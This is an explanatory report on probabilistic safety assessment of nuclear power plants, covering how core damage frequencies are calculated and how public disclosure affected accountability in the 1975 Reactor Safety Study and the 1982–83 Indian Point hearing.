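# Public disclosure of nuclear probabilistic safety assessment results and its accountability effects

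## What a plant safety assessment calculates and what counts as accountability

Probabilistic safety assessment (PSA) is a method of calculating how often a nuclear power plant would suffer a severe accident, what chain of failures would cause it, and what harm it would do to people nearby. American sources mostly call it probabilistic risk assessment. The British engineer F. R. Farmer proposed the general framework in 1967, and the US government published the first comprehensive PSA, the Reactor Safety Study, in 1975. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016), a guide by staff of the US nuclear regulator, reports that by 2012 every operating plant in the countries covered by an international survey had at least a basic PSA.

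Only some safety assessment results are public. Citizen groups, state governments and researchers have used the public ones in their arguments, and people who favor disclosure expect it to make plant owners and regulators more answerable for safety. Whether it does depends on the case. Judging a case requires knowing what the numbers mean and what it takes to hold an owner or a regulator to account.

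Most of the cases are American and involve the same parties. A licensee is the company that holds a plant's operating license. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is the federal agency that licenses and inspects the plants. "The Commission" means its commissioners, who set policy, and "NRC staff" means its employees, who review applications and carry out inspections. US law gives the public a right to take part in licensing. A citizen group, state or other party admitted to a licensing hearing is an intervenor, and each specific challenge it raises is a contention. A licensing board, a panel of NRC administrative judges, hears the contentions, and its rulings can be appealed to the Commission. Luis Reyes, then the agency's senior staff official, wrote in *Withholding Sensitive Unclassified Information Concerning Nuclear Power Reactors from Public Disclosure* (2004) that the public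 cannot participate meaningfully without information about a plant's design and operation.

### From a broken pipe to a core damage frequency

The analyst begins by listing initiating events, which are disturbances to normal operation such as a pipe break, a fire, an earthquake or a loss of power from the grid. For each one, the analyst draws an event tree, a diagram that splits into a success branch and a failure branch at every safety system or operator action the plant would need in response. Each route through the tree is an accident sequence that ends with the reactor core either safe or damaged. The analyst calculates the chance of failure at each split using a fault tree, which traces the failure back to its possible causes. *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* (Lochbaum, 2017) gives the example of an emergency pump that delivers no water because of a faulty control switch, an inadequate power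 supply or a valve that stays shut.

In this example with fictitious numbers, a small pipe connected to the reactor breaks once in 1,000 reactor-years (one reactor-year is one reactor running for one year), and the reactor then shuts down as it should. A high-pressure pump must replace the lost water, and it fails 2 times in 100. If it fails, the operators can open valves to lower the pressure so that a low-pressure pump can take over. This backup fails about 5 times in 100, 4 because the operators act too late and 1 because the equipment does not work. Whichever pump supplies the water, another system must carry heat away over the following days, and it fails 1 time in 1,000. The event tree has five routes, three of which end in core damage.

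| Route to core damage | Frequency per reactor-year, backup fails 5 in 100 | Frequency per reactor-year, backup fails 25 in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| High-pressure pump works, long-term cooling fails | 0.98 in a million | 0.98 in a million |
| High-pressure pump fails, backup works, long-term cooling fails | 0.02 in a million | 0.02 in a million |
| High-pressure pump and backup both fail | 1.0 in a million | 5.0 in a million |
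| Total for this tree | 2.0 in a million | 6.0 in a million |

Each frequency is the product of the numbers along its route. For instance, the bottom row of the middle column includes 1/1,000 × 2/100 × 5/100, or 1 in a million, for the loss of both pumps. The right-hand column shows how changing one judgment triples the total for the tree. After reading the control-room procedures, a reviewer concluded that operators with many alarms sounding and only a few minutes to act would be too late 24 times in 100 instead of 4.

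The plant's core damage frequency (CDF) is the sum of the frequencies of all damaging routes in all its trees. If the other trees in this example came to 18 in a million, the CDF would be 20 in a million before the correction and 24 in a million after it. A sixfold error about one human action would therefore change the published figure by only a fifth, and nobody could find the error from that figure alone.

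Siu and colleagues collected licensees' estimates for 61 US reactor units, most of them from 2008 or later, and found CDFs from about 4 to 100 in a million per reactor-year, with a median near 50. A CDF of 50 in a million is an average rate of one core damage accident per 20,000 reactor-years. It does not predict when one will happen. Across the whole US fleet, the rates add up to roughly 5 in 1,000 a year, or a 1 in 20 chance of an accident over a decade if the plants did not change.

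A Level 1 PSA stops at core damage. The NRC's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA)* explains that Level 2 models how the containment (the sealed structure around the reactor) responds to the accident, to calculate how much radioactivity escapes and how often. Its results include the large early release frequency (LERF), the calculated frequency of a large release before anyone can protect the people nearby. If the containment failed early in a tenth of the accidents in the example, the pipe break would add 0.2 in a million to the LERF. Siu and colleagues found LERF values from 0.08 to 30 in a million for 55 US units. Level 3 adds wind, rain, population and evacuation to estimate injuries, cancers and land contamination.

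The NRC's numeric safety goals concern deaths, but it uses core damage frequency (CDF) and large early release frequency (LERF) as stand-ins because these are easier to compute. In *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* (2000), David Lochbaum, a nuclear safety engineer at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, pointed out that only a handful of US plants had submitted a Level 3 assessment. People living near the other plants could learn how often the core might fail, but not how that would affect their town.

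### Where the figure is weak

A single published CDF summarizes a range of possible values. Siu and colleagues describe a plant whose analysts put a 90 percent probability on a CDF between 1 and 100 in a million. With the type of curve analysts commonly use, the most likely value is 1.4 in a million, the median is 10 and the mean is 27. All three come from the same analysis, so a reader needs to know which one the licensee has published. NRC guidance calls for the mean. In most of the wide-scope PSAs from the 1980s that reported a range, the top was at least about ten times the bottom. These ranges mostly reflect uncertainty about inputs, such as a pump's failure rate. They leave out uncertainty about the model's structure and about accidents missing from the model.

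Human error, as in the example, and common-cause failure are especially hard to estimate. In a common-cause failure, a single fault disables several machines that are supposed to back each other up. Suppose that two pumps each fail once in 100 demands. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail together once in 10,000 demands. If 1 failure in 20 comes from something they share, such as a bad maintenance procedure, both fail together about 6 times in 10,000 demands. The Reactor Safety Study already showed how much human error and common-cause failure matter, but estimates of both depend heavily on judgment.

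Lochbaum went further in 2000, arguing that analysts assumed plants met every safety requirement, had no design errors and did not age, and that workers made fewer mistakes than experience showed. Yet each year licensees reported more than a thousand violations and hundreds of design problems. Siu and colleagues answer part of this objection. NRC studies found that the component failure rates in PSAs generally agreed with operating records, and that the initiating event frequencies early analysts had taken from expert judgment were too high. Lochbaum and Siu can both be right, because a pump may fail in routine tests as often as the PSA assumes and still have a design flaw that disables it in the accident where it is needed.

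Omissions from a PSA can matter as much as wrong inputs. Early PSAs concentrated on reactors at full power, until a French study around 1990 showed that the CDF during shutdown could, under some conditions, be comparable to the CDF at full power. Many PSAs omit sabotage, and the ones Lochbaum examined also left out the pools that hold used fuel. Two published CDFs are therefore comparable only if they cover the same kinds of event.

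Operating experience offers a rough check on PSA results. After the 2011 Fukushima Daiichi accident, several researchers divided the number of reactor accidents worldwide by the years of operation and got CDFs between 100 and 2,000 in a million, well above most licensees' figures. Siu and colleagues object that this method treats all reactors as interchangeable and ignores later improvements, though they accept that a wide gap should prompt analysts to re-examine their methods. Using US experience alone, which includes one core damage accident in about 3,840 reactor-years, they estimate 300 in a million, with a range from 10 to 800. That range includes the licensees' median of 50, and the record is too short to confirm or refute the PSAs.

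### What a licensee or regulator can publish

Outsiders can check more of an assessment when more of it is disclosed. With only a headline number, they can compare plants and do little else. Lochbaum compared Sequoyah and Watts Bar, two Tennessee plants with the same owner and design. In the first calculations, an accident was about 13 times as likely at Watts Bar as at Sequoyah, and after some recalculation the ratio was 2. The comparison exposed a problem, but an outsider could not locate it from the two numbers alone. A summary adds the leading accident sequences and perhaps the main assumptions, so a knowledgeable reader can ask why a known hazard is missing. In a full report, the reader can find the operators' 4 in 100 and dispute it. Only someone with the working model and its inputs can replace that figure with 24 in 100 and see how the total changes.

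Access to inputs matters because informed analysts disagree about them. NRC staff maintain their own PSA model of every operating US plant. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Evaluation of Proposed NRC Modifications to the Probabilistic Risk Assessment Process* (2017) traced the differences between staff and licensee assessments largely to input assumptions and to where each side draws the boundaries of the problem. Lochbaum calculated in 2017 that, for ten serious inspection findings since 2000, the industry's risk figure averaged 12.7 percent of the NRC's. Licensees' models also contain proprietary calculations and software, and industry representatives worried about keeping that material secret even when the NRC was the only proposed new user.

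An extensive disclosure may still not help readers judge the risk of a particular plant. The NRC has published the reports of a full Level 3 study of a volunteer plant, but they describe the plant as it was in 2012, and some of the information has been altered. The NRC warns that the reports are not suitable for assessing that plant's risk.

US policy on disclosing PSAs has shifted. In 1995 the Commission declared that the data behind PSAs used in regulatory decisions should be public where appropriate. By 2000 anyone could read the plant examinations of the early 1990s, but not most of the updated PSAs, because few licensees had sent them to the NRC. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the NRC told its staff to withhold material that would clearly help someone plan an attack. *Guidance on the Withholding from Public Disclosure of Sensitive, Unclassified Information* (Richards, 2004)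 records that staff took this to cover plant examinations, PSA updates, models and results. Reyes argued later that year that hiding the list of important safety systems would achieve little, since it was already in the open literature. The Commission approved his guidance in November 2004 (Vietti-Cook, 2004, *Staff Requirements*). Under it the NRC releases risk information unless it reveals new or temporary weaknesses at a plant, according to the agency's slides on *Withholding Criteria*. Parties to a hearing may also see some withheld documents under a protective order, so intervenors can check some material that the public cannot see.

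Practice has not always matched the policy. In *Senseless Deprivation*, the Union of Concerned Scientists complained that the NRC had withheld hundreds of fire protection documents that the plant owners had never asked it to keep secret.

### When publication amounts to accountability

Publishing a PSA makes a plant more transparent, but that alone is not accountability. A standard definition, from Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), describes accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum in which the actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. Open information is a prerequisite because the forum needs something to examine. But a company that puts a report on a website for no particular audience, and does not have to reply to anyone, has not given an account in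 this sense. *The Uncertain Relationship between Transparency and Accountability* (Fox, 2007) distinguishes "soft" accountability, which consists of answers, from "hard" accountability, which adds consequences.

Applied to a PSA, the definition yields a test of five questions:

1. Did anyone publish a result, and in what form?
2. Could an outsider check it?
3. Was there a body that had to answer?
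4. Did something change?
5. Would it have changed anyway?

Many disclosures fall short of accountability because they do not oblige anyone to answer. A licensee can ignore a citizen group's letter about its operators' reaction times, but it has to respond once a licensing board admits the same point as a contention. The intervenor cannot punish anyone, but Bovens's definition of accountability does not require that power. Ombudsmen and audit offices usually cannot enforce their findings either, and leave that to a parliament.

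Bovens's definition of accountability requires only that consequences be possible, so a board that hears a challenge and rejects it has still held the licensee to account. The standard for an accountability gain here is stricter. It requires a corrected figure, a plant change, a regulatory decision or a sanction that followed because an outsider could examine a published result. This standard probably misses some real effects. Bovens notes that accountability also works by anticipation, and a licensee that expects hostile readers may do a more careful analysis, which leaves little trace.

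The last question is whether a change came from publishing the analysis or from doing it. PSA findings prompted the NRC's 1988 rule requiring every plant to be able to withstand a complete loss of alternating-current power for a specified time. The agency's engineers could have acted on those findings even if no outsider had read them. The case that publication had an effect is stronger where an outsider found the fault first, where the licensee or the NRC cited an outsider's challenge as its reason for acting, or where either had earlier refused to make the same change. Without such evidence, it is safer to conclude that the change came from the analysis and that publication had no demonstrable effect.

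## The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 and the criticism that followed its release

US officials published estimates of the harm a reactor accident could do long before they published an estimate of how often one would happen. The early estimates came from the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power until the NRC took over regulation in January 1975. The AEC's *Theoretical Possibilities and Consequences of Major Accidents in Large Nuclear Power Plants* (WASH-740), finished in March 1957, estimated the effects of the worst possible accident at a reactor of 500 thermal megawatts. The study placed the reactor 30 miles upwind of a major city, according to Nuclear Monitor (2007), a newsletter critical of nuclear power. The Environment & Society Portal's *The Brookhaven Report (WASH-740)* gives the results as 3,400 deaths, 43,000 injuries and $7 billion in property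 damage. The analysts judged such an accident extremely unlikely but did not calculate its probability.

The AEC had the work redone in the mid-1960s. The new estimates of 45,000 deaths, 100,000 injuries and $17 billion in damage were not published until 1973. Until then, anyone citing the government's estimate of deaths was using a figure that the AEC's own later work had raised thirteenfold.

Some accounts confuse the 1957 report with its update. Lochbaum wrote in 2017 that the Atomic Energy Commission kept the 1957 report from the public until someone leaked it to the Union of Concerned Scientists in 1973, but volume 12 of *Nuclear Science Abstracts*, which covers 1958, has an entry and abstract for the report, and the government's *Monthly Catalog* lists it by number and title. Lochbaum's date fits the update. Outsiders later knew the update's file well enough to request single papers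 from it. Grossman (1980), a journalist, requested Document 136, a letter of April 1965.

### A frequency to go with the consequences

In August 1972 the AEC's chairman told Congress that the agency had begun a study to help decide the future of the Price-Anderson Act, the law on liability for nuclear accidents. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* quotes Stephen Hanauer, one of the agency's senior technical advisers, wondering, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, directed the work, and Saul Levine of the AEC ran it from day to day. The study took three years, 60 people and about $4 million. The result was the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also called WASH-1400 or the Rasmussen report.

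Rasmussen's team drew event trees and fault trees for two plants, one of each main American reactor type, and extended the results to the 100 reactors it expected to be running by about 1980. It then calculated the health effects of 140,000 combinations of radioactive release, weather and population. The team estimated a core damage frequency of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, with a stated uncertainty of a factor of 5 either way. For 100 reactors, that meant a 1 in 200 chance of a core melt each year.

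Most readers saw only the executive summary, a short question-and-answer booklet with graphs and tables comparing reactors with other hazards. It put an American's yearly chance of dying at 1 in 4,000 from motor vehicles, 1 in 2 million from lightning and 1 in 5 billion from reactor accidents. It estimated that an accident at one of the 100 reactors would kill 1,000 or more people about once in a million years, as often as a meteor hitting a US population center would. The team wrote that it did not judge whether the risk was acceptable, but the NRC's press release called the report "soundly based and impressive" and repeated the comparisons.

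The graphs showed only the deaths expected soon after an accident. A footnote explained this, but the labels read simply "fatalities", and the difference is large. According to a table later in the summary, an accident with a probability of one in a million per reactor-year would cause 170 potentially fatal cancers a year, against 17,000 normally expected in the exposed population. Most of the extra cases would appear over a few decades, with about 5,000 over 30 years. The same summary gives a probability of only 1 in 3 million for an accident with 10 or more early deaths, so the one-in-a-million accident would appear in the graphs as fewer than 10 deaths.

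### From letters of comment to a congressional demand

The team had circulated a draft in August 1974 and received about 90 letters, including one from the AEC's own regulatory staff. Muntzing, in *Review of the Reactor Safety Study*, agreed that the risk was very low but thought parts of the consequence calculation were optimistic. An American Physical Society panel was working on reactor safety at the time but did not review the study. The summary of the panel's report, published in Physics Today in July 1975, calls for a much larger program of safety research to reduce the remaining uncertainties. The panel's main influence on the dispute came later, when three of its members joined the committee that examined the study's final report.

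Pressure from Congress forced the NRC to have the study reviewed. Morris Udall, who chaired the House committee responsible for the NRC, held hearings in June 1976, and his staff published a critical report in January 1977. In March he asked the NRC to convene a group that included critics and have it write a new summary. NRC chairman Marcus Rowden declined, replying that the summary expressed the views of the team that wrote it and that a second one by other people would not change that. He offered an independent review of the comments and methods instead. Udall gave way on the summary but insisted that the reviewers explain what the study "does and does not tell us about reactor safety". The resulting report, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues' *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1978), includes the exchange.

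Harold Lewis, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, chaired the seven-member committee, which included past critics and defenders of the study. The committee was not fully independent, though its findings were harsh. Levine, by then the NRC's research director, recruited Lewis and helped him draft the charter and the list of members. Robert Budnitz, one of the members, became Levine's deputy a month before the committee reported.

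### What the Lewis committee found

Lewis and colleagues endorsed the use of event trees and fault trees and called the study a large advance on earlier work. They could not tell whether its core damage frequency was too high or too low, but they were certain that the range around it was too narrow, though they could not say by how much. The study team had too little data for many inputs, had not carried all the uncertainties through the calculation, and had applied results from two plants to 98 others without widening the range. Many boiling water reactors, for example, lacked an automatic pump trip that made one class of accident ten times less likely at the plant the team had analyzed.

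The most heated argument concerned common-cause failures. To estimate the chance that three adjacent control rods would all fail to shut down a boiling water reactor, the team began with a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 for a single rod. If the rods fail independently, all three fail once in a trillion demands. If 1 failure in 100 has a cause that disables every rod, all three fail once in a million demands. The team had no way to choose between these bounds, so it multiplied them and took the square root:

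√(10⁻¹² × 10⁻⁶) = 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion.

An ordinary average of the same two numbers is about one in two million, 500 times higher. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness "boggles the mind", because the lower bound was absurd and nothing suggested that the truth lay midway between the two on a logarithmic scale. NRC staff had estimated the failure rate of whole shutdown systems from operating experience, including a German reactor where a test had found the shutdown system inoperable. Their estimate, about 6 failures in 100,000 demands, was four to five times the study's.

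Critics had focused on this calculation before the committee met because, according to Lewis and colleagues, it was one of the few disputed steps with a definite mathematical form. The team had relied on judgment elsewhere, so each side could only assert that the other was wrong.

Critics found other errors because the team had published its inputs. When commenters worried about contaminated groundwater, the team replied that radioactive strontium in a small river would stay well below the permitted concentration. Lewis and colleagues repeated the calculation with the study's own figures, a release of more than 100 curies a day into a flow of 13,000 cubic feet per second, and got a concentration ten times the limit.

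The committee also examined the team's analysis of the March 1975 fire at Browns Ferry, an Alabama plant, where four relief valves failed after five and a half hours because they had run out of compressed air. The team had treated the timing as random and calculated a 63 percent chance that the valves would have failed sooner. The committee remarked that, by the same reasoning, a car that goes 250 miles on a full tank has a 15 percent chance of going 500 miles on the next.

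Such checks were hard because the report was nearly a foot thick, had no index, and spread its calculations across several appendices. Lewis and colleagues judged that this had crippled many attempts at peer review. The team had also responded poorly to its critics. One reviewer told the committee that 34 of the 45 deficiencies his company had found in the draft were still in the final version. Commenters had repeatedly asked the team to label the graphs "early fatalities", but it had not done so. Lewis and colleagues also faulted the critics, many of whose comments contained no analysis or evidence of error.

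Besides raising technical objections, the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Risks of Nuclear Power Reactors* (1977) cited two memoranda in which E. Gilbert, a member of the study team, outlined two ways to handle quality assurance, the checks meant to ensure that a plant matches its design. The team could collect only evidence that the checks worked, or it could study the deficiencies that inspectors had found. Gilbert recommended the second option, but the final report left out a long section on the subject. Daniel Ford, the group's executive director, told the Lewis committee that the team had been dishonest. The committee rejected the charge but strongly disapproved of the team for even considering the first option. One committee member, Frank von Hippel, dissociated himself from this part of the committee's report.

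The team said it had left the section out as irrelevant to its task. Gilbert, one of the analysts, gave another reason. He wrote that the inspectors' findings were indisputable, but that leaving them out had been right because they could feed "the worst fears and insecurities of the professional intervenors".

Lewis and colleagues criticized the executive summary most severely. They said it described the report poorly, was written to soothe the public, and understated both the consequences of accidents and the uncertainty of the probabilities.

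### The withdrawal of January 1979

In a statement on January 18, 1979, the NRC accepted the committee's findings and withdrew "any explicit or implicit past endorsement" of the executive summary. It agreed that the peer review had been inadequate, and it no longer regarded the study's estimate of the overall risk as reliable. It required staff to send the Lewis report and the new statement to every known recipient of the study, to enclose both with any future copies, and to find out how far past licensing decisions had relied on the study's numbers.

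The Commission still allowed staff to use the study's methods to compare one accident sequence or design with another, and it supported wider use of PSA in regulation. But it barred staff from using the study's probabilities as the principal basis for any regulatory decision.

News coverage concentrated on the reversal. *Nuclear Reactors*, a MacNeil/Lehrer Report television program broadcast that month, opened by reporting that some official reassurance about nuclear safety had been unfounded and that opponents of nuclear power had received a psychological boost. But the Lewis committee had not found that reactors were more dangerous than Rasmussen's team had calculated. The electricity industry replied with *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, which drew on earlier critiques by the Electric Power Research Institute. It argued that Rasmussen's study could have understated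 risk by less than a factor of 4 and that its numbers were probably too high.

The withdrawal counts as an accountability gain, and the evidence that publication mattered is strong. The NRC had praised the report in 1975 and refused to replace the summary in 1977, and in its own statement it traced the Lewis committee to Udall's letters. Internal doubts had not been enough. In a May 1975 memorandum quoted by Lochbaum, five months before the press release, Hanauer wrote, "You can make probabilistic numbers prove anything." The gain was limited to what the agency told the public and how its staff could use the numbers. The Commission did not replace the estimate it disowned with a better one, and its statement did not require changes at any plant.

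The study did lead to one physical change. The team found that a problem with check valves, which are supposed to let water flow in only one direction, was the largest contributor to core melt at the pressurized water reactor it analyzed. According to Lewis and colleagues, the problem had been dealt with at the affected reactors by 1978. They do not credit any outside reader, so the change appears to have come from doing the analysis rather than from publishing it.

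### The warning before Three Mile Island

On March 28, 1979, ten weeks after the Commission's statement, the core of Unit 2 at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. The plant had lost the normal flow of water to its steam generators. A relief valve then opened and failed to close, letting coolant escape. Operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling.

People have since claimed that the Reactor Safety Study had pointed to the kind of accident that happened at Three Mile Island. The best evidence is a passage that Lewis and colleagues wrote in September 1978, before the accident. They noted that Rasmussen's team had found transients (disturbances that require a shutdown), small losses of coolant, and human error to be important contributors to risk, and that neither the NRC's research nor its regulatory priorities adequately reflected this. The accident involved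 all three.

The claim is weaker as a forecast of the particular accident. Neither of the two plants in the study had Three Mile Island's reactor design. Lewis and colleagues also believed that the study team had probably underrated how much operators would help in an emergency, as those at Browns Ferry had. But they warned that operators might also make an accident much worse in ways that event trees capture badly, as happened at Three Mile Island.

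The accident makes the study's core damage frequency (CDF) look low, but a single accident does not show that it was wrong. A month before the accident, Hendrie (1979), in *Testimony of Chairman Joseph M. Hendrie*, told a House subcommittee that about 440 reactor-years of commercial operation supported the NRC's approach to safety. The chance of a core melt in that much operation was about 2 percent at the study's figure of 50 in a million per reactor-year, and about 10 percent at the top of its stated range, 250 in a million.

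Several things kept the warning from being used. The executive summary, the part of the study that most people read, left it out, mentioning pipe breaks "of various sizes" and operator errors without ranking them. Few outside comments dealt with human error, which surprised Lewis and colleagues because the results depended on it so heavily. The public argument was about whether the total risk was tiny, and the committee thought the summary had diverted attention from more serious safety issues. The committee also described part of the NRC staff as having, at worst, a "siege mentality" after years of attack, defending even indefensible calculations.

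The agency's organization probably contributed too. A faulty valve can be fixed at the plants that have it, but acting on the finding that small leaks and human error were important meant changing what the NRC researched, inspected and required. Lewis and colleagues urged closer coordination between the staff who analyzed risk and the staff who wrote and enforced the rules. They also recommended that the NRC analyze precursors as they occurred, which led to a lasting program. In January 1979 the Commission told its staff to use PSA in setting research and inspection priorities, and asked for detailed procedures by June 30. The accident happened three months before that deadline.

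## The Indian Point hearing of 1982 and 1983

Six months after the accident at Three Mile Island, the Union of Concerned Scientists petitioned the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to close Indian Point, a nuclear station near New York City. The group wanted Unit 1 decommissioned and Units 2 and 3 shut down (Plaine, 1983, *Indian Point Special Proceeding*). Consolidated Edison (Con Edison) ran Unit 2, and the Power Authority of the State of New York ran Unit 3. About 218,000 people lived within ten miles of the station, the most at any of the 111 sites listed in the transcript and slides of an NRC staff briefing (*Discussion of Indian Point Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, 1984). The median site had about 24,000.

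In February 1980 Harold Denton, the NRC's director of reactor regulation, granted part of the petition. He let the reactors run, but he ordered better training and drills and told the owners to study ways of limiting the harm from a severe accident. The Commission neither endorsed nor overturned his decision. It called a special hearing before a licensing board that could only make findings and recommendations, and kept the final decision. In January 1981 it said it would base that decision mainly on how extreme Indian Point's risks were compared with those of other plants.

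Denton had not asked for a PSA, but the owners responded with one. GAO, the audit office of Congress, reported in *Response To Specific Questions On The Indian Point Probabilistic Safety Study* (1983) that they had started it in January 1980, a month before his order. GAO says their main reason was that the NRC and special interest groups were raising questions about the plants' risk. Outside pressure therefore helped prompt the analysis before there were any results to publish.

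### Earthquakes, wind and fire

More than 50 specialists worked for two years on the *Indian Point Probabilistic Safety Study* (1982). The plant's owners, the Power Authority of the State of New York and Con Edison, sent its twelve volumes, about 6,000 pages, to the NRC in March 1982. The study was a Level 3 PSA and covered earthquakes, storms and fires, which few earlier analysts had tried to include.

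The owners' analysts calculated a mean core damage frequency of one per 2,100 reactor-years for Unit 2. Fire accounted for 43 percent of it, earthquakes for 30 percent and high winds for 9 percent. For Unit 3 they calculated one per 5,300 reactor-years, with losses of coolant accounting for 61 percent and fire for 33 percent.

Unit 2's buildings explain part of the difference. Its control building, a frame covered with siding, stood in the corner of an L formed by other structures. A strong earthquake could make the control building and its neighbors sway apart and then collide, bringing the ceiling down on the control room. Hurricane winds threatened both the control building and the emergency diesel generator building.

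Fire was a danger at both units because most of the power, control and instrument cables ran through a single tunnel. NRC staff already knew about the tunnel, and the plants had alternate cables for the equipment engineers thought they would need after a fire. The PSA identified further scenarios in which a fire cut power to certain other pumps. The seals on the main coolant pumps could then overheat and leak, and the reactor would lose cooling water.

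### What Sandia corrected

The NRC hired Sandia National Laboratories, a government research center, to check the accident sequences. Sandia sent a preliminary report in August 1982 and finished in December. GAO describes several corrections.

The largest difference concerned hurricanes. Sandia's reviewers questioned the owners' assumptions about how often severe ones would strike, and estimated that hurricanes would cause core damage at Unit 2 about 20 times as often as the owners had calculated.

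Sandia's reviewers also found a possible accident that the owners' analysts had left out. One water system cooled both the seals on the main coolant pumps and the emergency pumps that would replace lost coolant, so a broken pipe in that system could start a leak and disable the equipment needed to deal with it. The reviewers ranked this accident as the leading contributor to core damage at Unit 3.

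Another correction arose because the owners' analysts calculated the results as though five possible design problems the owners had found during the study had already been fixed. Sandia's reviewers learned that the owners meant to postpone one of the fixes, which would have helped prevent accidents in which the control rods fail to stop the reaction. Without it, core damage from such accidents would be about 17 times as frequent at Unit 2 as the owners had estimated, and about 23 times as frequent at Unit 3.

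These errors were hard to find even with the full report. Sandia had six months, outside contractors and meetings with the study's authors, and one of its analysts still found some of the human error estimates "difficult to impossible" to evaluate.

Using Sandia's revisions, NRC staff estimated a CDF of 1,000 in a million for Unit 2 and about 670 in a million for Unit 3. The Unit 3 estimate was three and a half times the owners' mean, and the owners had been 90 percent confident that the CDF was no higher than about 560 in a million. The staff did not consider the differences significant, because it thought the owners' ranges were too narrow. The Lewis committee had made the same criticism of the Reactor Safety Study four years earlier.

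### Four plant changes

By September 1982 NRC staff had identified four weaknesses that together accounted for about 90 percent of the risk, and that autumn they discussed remedies with the owners. The owners volunteered to correct all four. At Unit 2 they put a bumper between the control building and the building next to it to soften a collision, and they accepted a rule requiring the reactor to shut down if a hurricane threatened the site. At both units they added alternate power cables for the pumps that protected the seals.

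| NRC staff estimate for Unit 2 | Before the changes | After the changes |
|---|---|---|
| CDF per reactor-year | 1,000 in a million | About 350 in a million |
| Early deaths per reactor-year | About 0.15 | 0.015 |
| Cancer deaths per reactor-year | About 2 | 0.2 |

The CDF in the right-hand column is the sum of the frequencies of the accident types on the staff's list. The earlier death figures are approximate because they rest on a statement by Frank Rowsome, the staff's main witness, that the risk had been about ten times higher before the changes.

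The CDF fell by about two-thirds while the expected deaths fell by nine-tenths, because the changes mostly prevented accidents that would also have disabled containment cooling. The staff expected the containment to hold in about 80 percent of core melts if that cooling worked, but expected slowly rising pressure to break it about 40 percent of the time if the cooling failed.

The expected deaths are small because the staff multiplied large consequences by low frequencies. For an earthquake strong enough to make the containment collapse, it assumed that everyone nearby would be stuck outdoors for 24 hours, and calculated about 8,600 early deaths in average weather. It put the frequency of this accident at 0.7 in a million per reactor-year:

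8,600 × 0.7/1,000,000 = 0.006 early deaths per reactor-year.

That single accident accounts for about two-fifths of the early deaths in the right-hand column.

One disputed input was the chance that molten fuel falling into water would cause a steam explosion violent enough to break the containment. The staff assumed 1 in 10,000, but a separate Sandia report had just concluded that the chance could be anywhere between zero and one. The staff kept its figure and asked outside experts to review the report.

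### The worst-case figures of November 1982

Sandia had also calculated the consequences of a severe radioactive release at each of 91 US reactor sites for the NRC's work on siting rules. The Canadian Coalition for Nuclear Responsibility, an advocacy group, reproduces the worst results and reports that Congress and the Washington Post published them on November 1, 1982. The headline of a 1982 Science News article, *Markey Elects to Release Reactor Risks*, credits Edward Markey, who chaired the House subcommittee responsible, with releasing the results.

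The worst case for one Indian Point reactor was 50,000 early deaths and 14,000 later deaths from cancer, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Impacts of a Terrorist Attack at Indian Point Nuclear Power Plant*. An NRC official told the press that such an accident was less likely than "a jumbo jet crashing into a football stadium during the Superbowl".

Sandia objected that its report had not tabulated the peak values. It also pointed out that the Post's table wrongly presented some financial figures as the possible cost of an accident, when they were expected costs over a plant's lifetime, already weighted by the frequency of a release. In a briefing on the siting study, NRC staff told the Commission that critics had made the opposite complaint: the agency misled the public when it was not honest about the worst case, especially since so many people doubted its low probabilities.

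Both sides had a point. The peak figure depends on unusually bad weather, and the staff's average for a collapsed containment at Unit 2 was 2,300 early deaths if evacuation worked. But multiplying an average by a tiny frequency hides how bad an accident could be, and critics trusted the frequency less than any other part of the calculation. Markey's disclosure made the worst case public two months before the board began hearing testimony on risk. In that testimony, the staff gave the consequences of each type of radioactive release both on their own and multiplied by their probabilities, though it did not attribute this to Markey's disclosure.

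### The hearing and the decision of 1985

The board admitted 17 parties besides the staff and the two owners, and began in June 1982 with emergency planning. It suspended the hearing in July while the Commission issued further guidance. The Commission told the board to screen out contentions that were unlikely to help answer its questions. According to the NRC, the board could take up a proposed safety measure only if it found that the plants still posed a significant risk and that the measure would reduce that risk significantly. Testimony on risk began in January 1983. When the record closed on April 29, the board had sat for 55 days, heard from about 221 witnesses and produced more than 15,000 pages of transcript.

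The intervenors could not afford a PSA of their own, so they challenged the owners' PSA. They argued that it left out sabotage, relied on arbitrary judgments where data were scarce, and could miss accidents in which small failures in separate systems combine. One contention was that the risk was high as far away as New York City. The staff had to respond, and calculated that within 50 miles the plants added about 11 parts in a million to the ordinary risk of dying of cancer.

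An intervenor and a consultant to the NRC's advisory committee on reactor safety pointed out that an earthquake or hurricane severe enough to damage the plant would also hinder evacuation. The staff acknowledged in testimony that the owners had therefore probably underestimated the health effects. Reviewers could not determine by how much, because the owners' consequence model was a proprietary computer program.

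The Commission's main question was how Indian Point compared with other plants, but no party offered a complete comparison. Zion, near Chicago, was the only other plant with a comparable analysis of earthquakes and storms. The staff concluded that Indian Point's total risk to the surrounding population was within the range of other plants, but could not say whether it was average or above average.

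The board sent its recommendations to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission on October 24, 1983. According to Con Edison, the board concluded unanimously that the reactors posed no undue risk. Its chairman, James Gleason, dissented from part of the recommendations, and the Commission's *Order* (1984) directed the staff to comment on his dissent. Con Edison replied that the dissent did not reveal broad disagreement.

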